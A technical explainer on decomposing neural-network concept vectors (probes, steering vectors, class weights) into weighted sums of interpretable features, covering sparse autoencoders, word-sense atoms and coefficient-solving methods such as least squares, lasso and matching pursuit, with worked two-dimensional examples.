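# Interpreting concept vectors in neural networks as weighted combinations of readable features

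## Concept vectors, readable features and coefficients

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Many concepts people can name, such as stripes in a picture or the truth of a statement, correspond to directions in the space of these lists, called *concept vectors*. Researchers use concept vectors to detect a concept inside a network and to change what the network does. The vectors are hard to understand because each is a list of hundreds or thousands of unlabeled numbers.

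One remedy is to rewrite the vector as a weighted sum of labelled vectors. Suppose an image classifier's vector for "zebra" is a lot of "stripes", some "horse" and a little "grass". The weights then show roughly which features the classifier uses to recognize a zebra, and the grass suggests that it has learned to use the background of its training photographs. Computational linguists worked on this idea for word meanings in the mid-2010s, and researchers now apply it to image classifiers and large language models. How much the weights can be trusted depends on the kind of vector being studied, which labelled vectors are available and how the weights are calculated.

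### Activations and directions

For each input, every layer of a network produces a list of numbers called the layer's *activation*. A list of 4,096 numbers marks a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, just as two numbers mark a point on a map. Language models process text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and have an activation for each token at each layer. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, that activation is usually the *residual stream*. It starts as a vector for the token itself, and each layer adds its output to it.

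*Reading* along a direction w from an activation a means multiplying their corresponding entries and adding up the products. The result, the dot product w·a, is a single number that grows as the activation extends further in that direction. *Writing* along a direction means adding some multiple of it to the activation and running the rest of the network on the changed activation.

### Three kinds of concept vector

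The most familiar concept vector is the weight vector of a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the activations of a finished network. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes collecting examples that show the concept and examples that do not, recording the activation a for each, and fitting a weight vector w and an offset b so that the score w·a + b separates the two groups. The vector w is perpendicular to the flat boundary between them. Researchers who work on images often call w a *concept activation vector*.

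Researchers can also compute a concept vector without a classifier, by subtracting the mean activation of examples without the concept (μ₀) from the mean activation of examples with it (μ₁). This *mean difference*, Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀, points from the centre of the group without the concept to the centre of the group with it. When they add it to a language model's activations as the model generates text, it acts as a *steering vector* and shifts the text towards, say, a more favourable tone.

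The network also has concept vectors of its own. The last layer of an image classifier has one weight vector wₖ for each class k, and the score for that class is wₖ·a + bₖ, where a is the previous layer's activation. Similarly, a language model has one vector for each token in its vocabulary, so its classes are the possible next tokens.

Probes and class weight vectors read from activations, while steering vectors write to them. The network uses its class vectors to reach an answer, but it doesn't use a probe, which can pick up whatever tends to accompany the concept. In an example from Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, French text is disproportionately about men, so a probe for French could also pick up maleness. The French direction they take from the model's output-word vectors, by comparing pairs such as "king"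 and "roi", would not.

Many researchers use the same vector to detect a concept and to steer a model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested how well this works. They built a graded series of directions, from a statistically optimised probe to the mean difference, and tried each one at both tasks in three language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They held constant how much the steering disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text. For both truthfulness and sentiment, in every model, the direction that detected the concept best differed from the one that steered best, which was nearer to the mean difference. The two directions differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A good probe tilts away from directions in which the examples vary for reasons other than the concept. Statisticians distinguish the *filter*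 that best extracts a signal from the *pattern* along which the signal moves the data. A concept such as truthfulness therefore has at least two legitimate vectors, and the weighted sums of features that describe them may differ.

### The decomposition

Whichever kind of vector is at issue, the equation is the same:

v = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ + r

Here v is the concept vector. Each f is a *readable feature*, a neuron or direction with a name or description that a person can understand, and the full set of these features is the *dictionary*. Each c is a *coefficient*, the amount of that feature in the sum. A negative coefficient subtracts the feature. The *residual* r is what remains of v after subtracting the sum, which may be noise or a part of the concept that the dictionary has no feature for.

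In a two-dimensional example, "fur" is the direction (1, 0), "whiskers" is (0, 1), and the vector for "cat" is (3, 1). Then cat = 3·fur + 1·whiskers, with no residual. Without whiskers in the dictionary, the best available sum is 3·fur, which leaves a residual of (0, 1). If the dictionary contains fur, whiskers and a third feature, "pointed ears", at (0.6, 0.8), the original sum still works, but 2.25·fur + 1.25·pointed ears also equals cat exactly. Real dictionaries often have many more features than the space has dimensions, so there is usually more than one possible sum. Researchers usually narrow the choice by looking for a sum that uses few features.

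### Four dictionaries

Every network has a built-in dictionary, its *neurons*. In a transformer, these are the hidden units of the multilayer perceptron blocks. Each neuron produces a single number and adds that number times a fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). The fixed vector can serve as an f. Researchers long distrusted neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores them in overlapping groups of neurons.

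Work from late 2026 has reopened the question of whether individual neurons are readable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Even if neurons are readable, though, an explanation may need a long list of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai set the same error budget for 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but more neurons overall. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

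Another way to build a dictionary is to collect labelled examples, such as pictures of grass, wheels and striped surfaces, train a probe for each label, and use the probes' weight vectors as features. The features' names are as accurate as the labels, and the dictionary covers only the concepts that someone thought to label. A probe's weight vector can therefore be either the vector v to be explained or one of the features that explain it.

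*Word embeddings* are vectors that a program learns for words based on which other words appear near them in a large body of text, so words with similar uses have vectors that lie close together. Each vector is already labelled with its word. *Word Equations* (2020) expresses the vector for "carbon" as 0.79 nitrogen + 0.3 fossil + 0.13 wood + 0.11 global + 0.1 atoms, along with smaller terms and some grammatical ones, such as −0.38 for capitalization. The listed words reflect carbon's place among the chemical elements and its connection to fuel and climate. The sum for "reefs" leads with 0.68 islands but also contains −0.0041 witches, a term too small to interpret. Using words as a dictionary for an image network requires a model, such as OpenAI's CLIP, that represents words and images in the same vector space.

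Much recent work on language models takes its dictionary from a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). This is a small network that researchers train to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned stock. Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, give the standard form, which in slightly simpler notation is:

z = σ(E·a + p)

â = D·z + q

The encoder matrix E turns the activation a into a longer list z, with one number for each dictionary entry, or *latent*. The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero; a common choice simply replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder matrix D then builds â, an approximation of a, from the few latents that remain active, and p and q are constant offsets. Each latent has an encoder direction (a row of E) that detects it and a decoder direction (a column of D) that writes it. Training looks for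 the matrices and offsets that minimise

½‖â − a‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in z)

so λ sets a price on each active latent. In a decomposition, the columns of D usually play the part of the f's.

Latents are not labelled when they are learned. Zheng and colleagues describe the common way to label them, which is to run a large body of text through the model, gather the passages on which a latent is most active, and ask a language model for a short description. The set of directions is also somewhat arbitrary. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, note that small changes in dictionary size or training produce very different SAEs that reconstruct the activations about equally well.

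### The linear representation hypothesis

Interpreting concept vectors this way makes sense only if networks store concepts as directions, an assumption called the *linear representation hypothesis*. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found five papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. The strong form of the hypothesis covers all the features that networks use, while the weak form covers only some. Counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, are evidence against the strong form. The weak form is so loose that hardly any finding could refute it.

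Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linearity to specify the model, the layer, the feature and the data. One of their cases shows why the choice of feature matters. Researchers trained linear probes on a model of the board game Othello to tell black pieces from white ones, and the probes were only 62–75% accurate. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99% at one of the middle layers. The network had a direction for who owned each piece, which the colour labels did not capture.

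The word "linear" also covers several ideas. Park and colleagues separate three of them: that all pairs differing in one concept (king and queen, man and woman) differ along a shared direction, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it without changing other concepts. Decomposition needs something more, which *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists as a sense of its own: activations must be additive mixtures of feature directions. Zheng and colleagues write this as

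a = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₙfₙ + q

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i, most strengths are zero for any given input, and the directions are nearly at right angles to one another although they far outnumber the dimensions of the space.

If this holds, each coefficient of a steering vector is the amount by which steering turns one feature up or down, because adding v = c₁f₁ + … + cₙfₙ to the activation moves the strength of each feature from zᵢ to zᵢ + cᵢ. For the mean difference, the coefficient on feature i is the feature's average strength over the examples with the concept minus its average strength over the examples without it. This follows from averaging the equation over each group and subtracting, which cancels the constant q.

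A probe allows no such simple reading. Its score is

v·a = c₁(f₁·a) + … + cₙ(fₙ·a) + r·a

which is a weighted sum of readings along the features, and a feature may have earned its weight only by cancelling noise in another.

The hypothesis also does not imply that a concept has one correct decomposition. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) makes this point about superposition: even when a concept has a direction, the direction researchers estimate from a limited set of contrasting examples may include other factors that happened to occur alongside the concept.

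### Origins in word vectors

Both the hypothesis and the decomposition build on earlier work on word embeddings. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", as if a single direction represented gender. Some directions therefore had meanings, but the individual entries of the vectors were still hard to interpret.

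In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) wanted to replace those entries with ones that people could read. They took four existing sets of word vectors and applied *sparse coding*, which learns a dictionary and the coefficients together. It minimises the squared error of the sums plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which drives most of them to exactly zero. With GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, the vectors grew from 300 numbers to 3,000, of which 91% were zero.

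They then asked three judges to find the intruder in sets of five words. Four of the words ranked at the top of one dimension, and the intruder came from the bottom half. In "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity". The judges found it 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% of the time with the sparse ones, compared with 20% for random guessing. The top words of one sparse dimension include "fracture", "breathing", "wound" and "tissue", while those of one original dimension include "combat", "honor", "bow" and "trim". The judges still missed 29% of the intruders with the sparse vectors, so many of the sparse dimensions had no obvious theme. The sparse vectors also did better as inputs to other language tasks, by 4.2 points on average.

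This made coefficients readable without settling what they measured. For words with several meanings, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, had an answer. "Tie" can be a piece of clothing, a drawn match or an act of fastening, yet it has a single vector. They argued that

v(tie) ≈ α₁·v(tie₁) + α₂·v(tie₂) + α₃·v(tie₃) + …

where v(tie₁) is the vector that the clothing sense would have received if someone had gone through the text and marked every occurrence with its sense. For a word with two senses that occur n₁ and n₂ times, the coefficients are n₁/(n₁ + n₂) and n₂/(n₁ + n₂). If 70 of every 100 uses of "tie" concerned clothing and 30 concerned football, its vector would be about 0.7 of the clothing vector plus 0.3 of the football vector.

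The proof uses a mathematical model of how text arises, in which a word's vector is found by averaging the vectors of the surrounding words over all its occurrences, then applying a fixed linear transformation. The overall average is a weighted sum of the averages for each sense of the word, where each weight is that sense's share of the occurrences. The linear transformation doesn't change these weights. The coefficients of the mean difference come from the same arithmetic.

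Arora and colleagues tested the formula by creating artificial ambiguous words. They picked random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with a single invented word throughout the text, and trained vectors for the invented words. With ten pairs, the predicted and trained vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. With 30,000 pairs, which took up about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still above 0.7. For real ambiguous words, they built a vector for each sense from the definitions and example sentences in WordNet, an electronic dictionary, and measured how close the word's vector lay to the space of all weighted sums of its sense vectors. The average cosine was between 0.72 and 0.76. This is far from chance, because a random vector in 300 dimensions would be almost perpendicular to such a small space. Still, somewhat over 40% of the squared length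 of a typical word vector was not explained by its senses, though a paragraph of dictionary text gives only a crude estimate of a sense.

In ordinary use nobody has the sense vectors, and the vector for "tie" cannot reveal them by itself, since infinitely many sums produce it. The solution was to make all words share one dictionary. Arora and colleagues ran sparse coding over the whole vocabulary with about 2,000 directions, which they named *atoms of discourse*, and allowed each word at most five. With far fewer atoms than words, each atom has to serve many words, so an atom that helps to build "tie" has to help with "trousers" and "blouse" too. A reader can tell what an atom stands for from the words nearest to it. These are the five for "tie":

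| Words nearest to the atom | Sense of "tie" that they suggest |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | article of clothing |
| season, teams, winning | sporting fixture |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | drawn match |
| wires, cables, wiring | cord or connection |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo | none (an error) |

The last atom or two for a word are often wrong in this way. A word's atoms tend to be quite different from one another, so the squares of their coefficients add up to roughly the squared length of the word's vector. Allowing more atoms divides this fixed total among more coefficients, until the smallest are indistinguishable from noise. Arora and colleagues therefore stopped at five atoms. Most coefficients were positive, although the method didn't require it. Arora and colleagues suggest that the topics present explain a word's appearances better than the topics that are absent.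 The frequency formula holds for true sense vectors, but an atom only approximates a sense, so its coefficient is an approximate guide to how often people use the word in that sense.

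## How the coefficients are computed

Unlike in sparse coding, researchers usually have a dictionary already and want only the coefficients for one new vector. They have several ways to get them, and the methods can disagree even about whether a coefficient is positive or negative. Two features in two dimensions are enough to show why. Suppose an image model has these directions:

f₁ = (1, 0), "dog"

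f₂ = (0.8, 0.6), "wolf"

v = (0.2, 0.6), the concept vector for "wild"

Both features have length 1. They are only 37 degrees apart because dogs and wolves look alike, and their dot product, f₁·f₂, is 0.8.

### Dot products

The simplest method is to take the dot product of v with each feature, which gives 0.2 for dog and 0.52 for wolf. With n features in a space of d dimensions, this takes n × d multiplications. For 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 268 million, which a graphics processor finishes in well under a second.

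These numbers show how far v extends along each feature, but they usually don't add up to v. Here 0.2·dog + 0.52·wolf = (0.616, 0.312), and the error has 64% of v's squared length. Leaving dog out would roughly halve it. The sum counts the overlap between the two features twice. If v is c₁f₁ + c₂f₂, then its dot products are

v·f₁ = c₁ + 0.8c₂

v·f₂ = 0.8c₁ + c₂

so each one mixes a feature's own coefficient with its neighbour's. Dot products and coefficients coincide only when the features have length 1 and are at right angles, which would turn the 0.8 into 0.

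### Least squares

Solving the two equations gives c₁ = −0.6 and c₂ = 1, which reproduce the "wild" vector exactly, since −0.6·(1, 0) + 1·(0.8, 0.6) = (0.2, 0.6). "Wild" is therefore wolf minus 0.6 of dog. Its dot product with dog is still positive because one unit of wolf extends 0.8 in the dog direction, and subtracting 0.6 leaves 0.2.

For a larger dictionary, the method of least squares minimises the squared length of the residual, ‖v − Dc‖², where the columns of D are the features and c is the list of coefficients. When the features are independent of one another, the answer is

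c = (DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀv

Dᵀv is the list of dot products from the previous method. DᵀD is a table of the features' dot products with one another, and multiplying Dᵀv by its inverse removes the overlap between features.

For n features in d dimensions, building the table takes about n²d multiplications, and inverting it takes about n³. This is trivial for a few hundred labelled concepts, but the table for 65,536 features has 4.3 billion entries. The formula also fails when there are more features than dimensions, because the table then has no inverse. Many weighted sums then equal the concept vector exactly, and software often returns the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. That solution tends to put a little weight on nearly every feature, so researchers who want a readable list have to restrict the coefficients.

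### Non-negative least squares

One restriction is to forbid negative coefficients. This suits sparse autoencoders, whose latents are usually zero or positive, and it produces descriptions that list only features that are present. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) builds the restriction into the dictionary by training a sparse autoencoder on steering vectors instead of activations and leaving out the decoder's constant offset, so that every reconstructed steering vector is a sum of the decoder's columns with non-negative weights.

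A standard iterative procedure finds the coefficients, since no single formula gives them. It starts with no features and adds the one with the largest positive dot product with the residual, the part of the concept vector not yet accounted for. It then fits the chosen features by least squares, drops any whose coefficient would be negative, and repeats until no unused feature has a positive dot product with the residual. Each round requires solving a small least-squares problem and making one pass through the dictionary.

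In the example, the procedure adds wolf with a coefficient of 0.52, which leaves a residual of (−0.216, 0.288). The procedure then stops because the residual's dot product with dog is negative (−0.216). Dog's coefficient is therefore 0, and 32.4% of the squared length is unexplained. The missing part is the subtraction of dog, which a non-negative sum cannot express unless the dictionary contains a "not dog" feature.

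### The lasso

The *lasso* allows negative coefficients but charges for their size. It minimises

½‖v − Dc‖² + λ(|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |cₙ|)

where a larger λ drives more coefficients to exactly zero. With features of length 1 at right angles, each coefficient is simply the dot product moved towards zero by λ, or zero if the dot product is smaller than λ, as a proof in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) shows in slightly different notation. When features overlap, the coefficients depend on one another, and a computer has to find them in rounds.

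*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) describes a common algorithm for computing the coefficients, called FISTA. Each round computes the current residual and its dot product with every feature, then changes each coefficient in proportion to its feature's dot product. Next, it moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping any that reach zero. FISTA also carries over some of the previous round's movement to converge faster. It typically needs 100 to 300 rounds, and for a single vector each round takes about two passes through the dictionary.

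With λ = 0.05, the example's solution is −0.35 for dog and 0.75 for wolf, which leaves 6.25% of the squared length unexplained. Without the speed-up and with a step size of 5/9, dog's coefficient is 0.083 after the first round, 0.004 after the second and −0.010 after the third. It starts out positive because dog's dot product with the concept vector is positive, and it becomes negative as wolf's coefficient grows.

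At λ = 0.12, dog's coefficient is zero and wolf's is 0.40. With wolf alone, the best-fitting coefficient would be 0.52, but the penalty also shrinks the coefficients it keeps. Researchers can undo this shrinkage by running ordinary least squares on the remaining features. SpLiCE, a method for describing images in words, combines the lasso with the ban on negative coefficients.

A more direct approach penalises the number of features instead of the size of their coefficients. *Line of Sight* (2025) does this for steering vectors in models that process both images and text. It searches for a sum of as few decoder directions as possible that points the same way as the steering vector. Solving this problem exactly is impractical for large dictionaries, so the method replaces the count with a smooth estimate, which it can reduce step by step.

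### Greedy pursuit

*Matching pursuit* chooses features one at a time. At each step, it finds the feature whose dot product with the residual, the part of the concept vector not yet explained, is largest in absolute value. It uses that dot product as the feature's coefficient and subtracts the feature times its coefficient from the residual. The first step picks wolf with a coefficient of 0.52, and the second picks dog with −0.216. About 21% of the concept vector's squared length is still unexplained, although the same two features could explain all of it with different coefficients.

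The shortfall arises because the wolf coefficient is computed before dog enters the sum. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the general case, in which v is α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ and the features have a dot product of ρ. Choosing f₁ first gives it a coefficient of α₁ + α₂ρ instead of α₁. If the coefficients and ρ are positive, the first feature chosen gets too much weight. In the example, dog's true coefficient is negative, so wolf gets too little. The classic algorithm removes only the component along the latest feature at each step, so it can return to an earlier feature and correct its coefficient. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a 1993 proof that the sum converges to the best approximation available. In the example, alternating between the two features brings the coefficients toward 1 for wolf and −0.6 for dog.

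*Orthogonal matching pursuit* reruns least squares on all the chosen features after every choice. With a limit of one feature, it gives wolf at 0.52, and with a limit of two it gives the exact answer. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, use it as a baseline for describing images with a dictionary of concepts. The residual it leaves is at right angles to every chosen feature. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) uses this property to subtract distracting concepts from the vector for a word or phrase, keeping the residual as a cleaner version of the concept.

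Plain matching pursuit makes about one pass through the dictionary for each feature in the description. The orthogonal version also solves a small least-squares problem on each pass. Both can choose a bad first feature, because a feature that lies between two relevant ones can have a larger dot product with the concept vector than either of them. Neither version removes a feature after choosing it, though the least-squares step may shrink its coefficient. Interpretable basis decomposition, an early method for image classifiers, also selects its concepts greedily.

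### Why 0.2 and −0.6 are both right

For dog, the dot product is 0.2 and the exact coefficient is −0.6. The dot product measures how closely v aligns with the dog direction, while the coefficient is the weight on dog when v is written as a weighted sum of the features. Which one matters depends on how v is used.

Suppose v is a linear probe for wildness, with weight vector w = (0.2, 0.6). Adding one unit of dog to an activation a raises the score from w·a to w·(a + f₁), an increase of w·f₁ = 0.2. The probe therefore responds slightly positively to dogs, so the dog coefficient of −0.6 does not mean that dogs lower the wildness score.

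Now suppose v is a steering vector. If activations are sums of the dictionary's features, adding v to an activation adds one unit of wolf and removes 0.6 units of dog. The dot product of 0.2 is therefore not an increase in dog. A later layer that detected dogs by taking the dot product with f₁ would register a rise of 0.2, but only because wolf also has a positive dot product with f₁. A layer that used the vector (1, −4/3) would register −0.6, the change in dog, because this vector's dot product is 1 with dog and 0 with wolf.

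The dot product gives a probe's response to each feature, and the solved coefficient gives the amount of each feature that a steering vector adds.

### Scale and contributions

The coefficient and the dot product both depend on the length of the feature's vector. If f₁ were (2, 0) instead of (1, 0), dog's coefficient would halve to −0.3 and its dot product would double to 0.4, even though the network would be the same. Length also affects which features a method picks. A longer vector needs a smaller coefficient to make the same contribution, so the lasso penalizes it less. It also has larger dot products, so matching pursuit tends to favor it. Nguyen and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by dividing each dot product by the length of the feature's vector.

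The usual remedy is to give every feature length 1. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) describes this as standard practice for the decoder directions of sparse autoencoders. Even then, coefficients of the same size can differ in importance. If the wolf feature is usually active at a strength of 20 and another feature at 0.5, a coefficient of 1 is a small change to the first and a large change to the second. To compare coefficients, a reader can divide each one by its feature's typical strength.

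The same problem arises in choosing latents by how much their average strength differs between examples with and without a concept. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) uses this method and acknowledges that it may favour a latent with large values over one with small values that separates the examples better.

Neither a coefficient nor a dot product shows what a feature contributed to the score of one particular input. That also depends on how much of the feature the input contains. Take an activation made of 3 units of dog and 1 unit of wolf, a = (3.8, 0.6). The probe's score is 1.12, and it splits up as

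3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.52 = 0.6 + 0.52

Dog contributes more than wolf to this input's score, although the probe responds less to each unit of it. It is also possible to split the score by the coefficients of the probe:

−0.6 × (f₁·a) + 1 × (f₂·a) = −2.28 + 3.4

The total is the same, but the −2.28 depends on f₁·a = 3.8, which includes 0.8 from the wolf, so it isn't what the dog in the picture contributed.

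In the nonlinear parts of a network, the response to a feature varies with the input. Kim, Han and colleagues (2024) account for this in the image classifier ResNet50 in *Decompose the Model*. They use the lasso to write the activation at each image position as a weighted sum of concept vectors, then multiply each coefficient by the rate at which the output changes with it, averaged as the activation grows from zero to its full size. For a linear probe, that rate is always w·fᵢ, so the calculation reduces to the first split.

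### The choice of inner product

The dot product is one of many *inner products*, or rules for measuring lengths and angles. Another inner product might give the second coordinate four times as much weight as the first. Whether the dot product is the right choice depends on whether the network's coordinates have any special status, and in some parts of the network they don't.

Park and colleagues show this for the final layer of a language model, where the dot product of the activation with a token's output vector gives that token's score. Multiplying all the output vectors by an invertible matrix A and all the activations by the transposed inverse of A leaves every dot product between them, and therefore every prediction, unchanged. The training loss depends only on the predictions, so it is the same for both versions, but the angles between the output vectors generally differ.

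Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, work out what such changes do to concept vectors. If each activation a becomes Aa, then features and steering vectors are multiplied by A too. A probe has to be multiplied by the transposed inverse of A, or it would no longer give the same scores. Doubling the second coordinate in the example turns dog into (1, 0) and wolf into (0.8, 1.2). The steering vector becomes (0.2, 1.2), and the probe becomes (0.2, 0.3). The numbers for dog and wolf change as follows:

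| What v is | Numbers for dog and wolf | Original coordinates | Second coordinate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Dot products | 0.2 and 0.52 | 0.2 and 0.52 |
| Probe | Exact coefficients | −0.6 and 1 | 0 and 0.25 |
| Steering vector | Dot products | 0.2 and 0.52 | 0.2 and 1.6 |
| Steering vector | Exact coefficients | −0.6 and 1 | −0.6 and 1 |

The rows that stay constant measure something about the network, either how a probe responds to a feature or how much of a feature a steering vector adds. The other rows depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. For example, the dog feature disappears from the probe's sum, although the probe gives every input the same score as before.

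Approximate sums are less stable than exact ones, even for steering vectors, because which residual is smallest depends on how length is measured. In the new coordinates, the non-negative fit gives wolf a coefficient of 0.77 instead of 0.52 and leaves 16.8% unexplained instead of 32.4%.

To choose a better inner product, Park and colleagues start from meaning. Whether a word is French or English has no bearing on whether it refers to a man or a woman, so the vectors for these two concepts should be at right angles. They call an inner product with this property for all such pairs a *causal inner product*. Under the assumption that a random word's value on one of these concepts says nothing about its value on the other, they derive a version that is easy to compute:

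⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ y

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary, a table of how their coordinates vary together. Dividing by it gives less weight to directions in which the vocabulary as a whole varies a lot.

The same matrix converts a direction for measuring a concept into one for changing it. In LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, Park and colleagues estimated a direction for each of 27 concepts and found that most pairs were nearly at right angles under the new inner product. The main exceptions were related concepts, such as different verb forms. When they added the converted male-to-female vector to the activation for "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word, and "king" dropped out of the top five. The likelihood of "King" relative to "king" did not change.

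The formula is still partly a choice, because Park and colleagues' argument leaves as many free numbers as the space has dimensions, and they set them all to 1 without a principle for doing so. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the right angles appear practically everywhere, including where they should not, which makes them weak evidence that the inner product captures meaning. The theory also covers only the final layer, while most dictionaries describe earlier ones. The ordinary dot product often works reasonably well. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends to place independent concepts almost at right angles in ordinary coordinates, even though the training objective doesn't require it.

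In a follow-up paper, *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) call adding a probe's weights directly to an activation a "type mismatch". Their method instead converts the activation into the average output vector that the model predicts, adds the probe's weights to that vector, and converts the result back. In one test, they used a probe to change verbs such as "maintain" to "maintains". Adding the probe directly also made unrelated words such as "to" more likely along the way, while their method mostly moved probability from one verb form to the other.

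Some methods change the inner product inside the solver. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) builds steering vectors from a few latents by minimising a cost based on the model's outputs. The solution has the same form as the least-squares solution, but with the table DᵀD replaced by DᵀRD, where the matrix R weights directions by their effect on that cost.

The choice of coordinates also matters when researchers learn a dictionary. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) considers an output layer that multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1. An error in the first direction then adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error as an equal error in the second, so a sparse autoencoder trained on the outputs concentrates on the first. In experiments on artificial data with known features, removing the scaling raised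 the average cosine between learned and true features from 0.50 to 0.84 when the true features had been created in the unscaled space, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.48 when they had been created in the scaled space. No single set of coordinates is best for all data, and in a real network nobody knows in advance which space the features belong to.

### Solving afresh or using an encoder

Least squares, the lasso and greedy pursuit all solve a separate problem for each vector. A sparse autoencoder's encoder is faster because it computes all the coefficients in one pass. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes this method as weak compared with established algorithms. Researchers can instead discard the encoder, keep the decoder as the dictionary and run a solver such as greedy pursuit. This also lets them choose how many features to use without retraining.

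An encoder whose rows equal the decoder's columns is the dot-product method with a cut-off. In the example, it would compute 0.2 and 0.52 and perhaps set the 0.2 to zero. Training can improve on this by changing the rows' directions to account for overlap between features. The rows (1, −4/3) and (0, 5/3) recover −0.6 and 1 exactly, though a standard encoder would then set the −0.6 to zero because it is negative.

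This works because there are only two features. Suppose the dictionary also contains "collar", f₃ = (0.6, −0.8), which overlaps with dog but not with wolf. The first row still gives 1 for dog and 0 for wolf, but it gives 1.67 for collar alone. No row can give 1 for dog and 0 for both wolf and collar, because in two dimensions only (0, 0) gives 0 for both, and it also gives 0 for dog. A solver can take the other features into account. Given the activation for dog plus collar, (1.6, −0.8), the exact sum with the smallest total of absolute coefficients is 1·dog + 1·collar, with a total of 2. The best exact sum without dog is 0.8·wolf + 1.6·collar, with a total of 2.4.

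The *amortisation gap* is the loss from using an encoder instead of solving for each input's coefficients separately. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) measured it on artificial data. Even when given the true dictionary, a standard encoder produced estimates whose correlation with the true strengths was nearly 10% lower than that of a network with an extra layer. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding, which solves for each input, beat all the encoders by more than 10%. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) also found that the advantage of their encoder-free method on artificial data grew as more features overlapped. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) drops the trained dictionary as well, using a stock of the model's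 own activations as the features and matching pursuit to find the coefficients.

Encoders are also sensitive to the length of the input vector. Doubling v doubles every least-squares coefficient, but an encoder has fixed offsets and cut-offs, so doubling its input can activate new latents. Naihin and Stambler found that many latents in a standard sparse autoencoder for Qwen3-8B responded mainly to long activations, whatever their direction. When they made the encoder depend mostly on direction, the single best latent's accuracy at recognising a labelled concept rose from 66.7% to 81.3%, averaged over eight tasks. Sentiment was the exception, perhaps because length carries information about it. Researchers usually choose a steering vector's length, which is one reason to be wary of putting the vector through an encoder trained on ordinary activations.

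### New combinations of features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether these methods still work when familiar features appear in new combinations. They created artificial activations by adding up a few active features from a dictionary with more features than dimensions. The task was to tell whether feature 1 was stronger than 0.5. In the training data, feature 1 appeared only with one half of the other features, and in the test data only with the other half. A probe could therefore do well in training by relying on features that accompanied feature 1, then fail on the test data.

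Given the true dictionary, FISTA was about 97% accurate on the new combinations for dictionaries of 50 to 10,000 features, so the activations still contained the information. A linear probe did worse. With up to 500 features, it reached 83%, compared with 92% for a method that learned its own dictionary by alternating between FISTA and updates to the features. Codes from sparse autoencoders gave no consistent advantage over a probe at any size.

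Concepts that are stored linearly can't always be read linearly. Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that when 100 of a million concepts are active at once, a solver needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, while linear readings need about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,096, so its activations could be exact sums of feature directions and still have too few dimensions for a linear probe to read every feature reliably.

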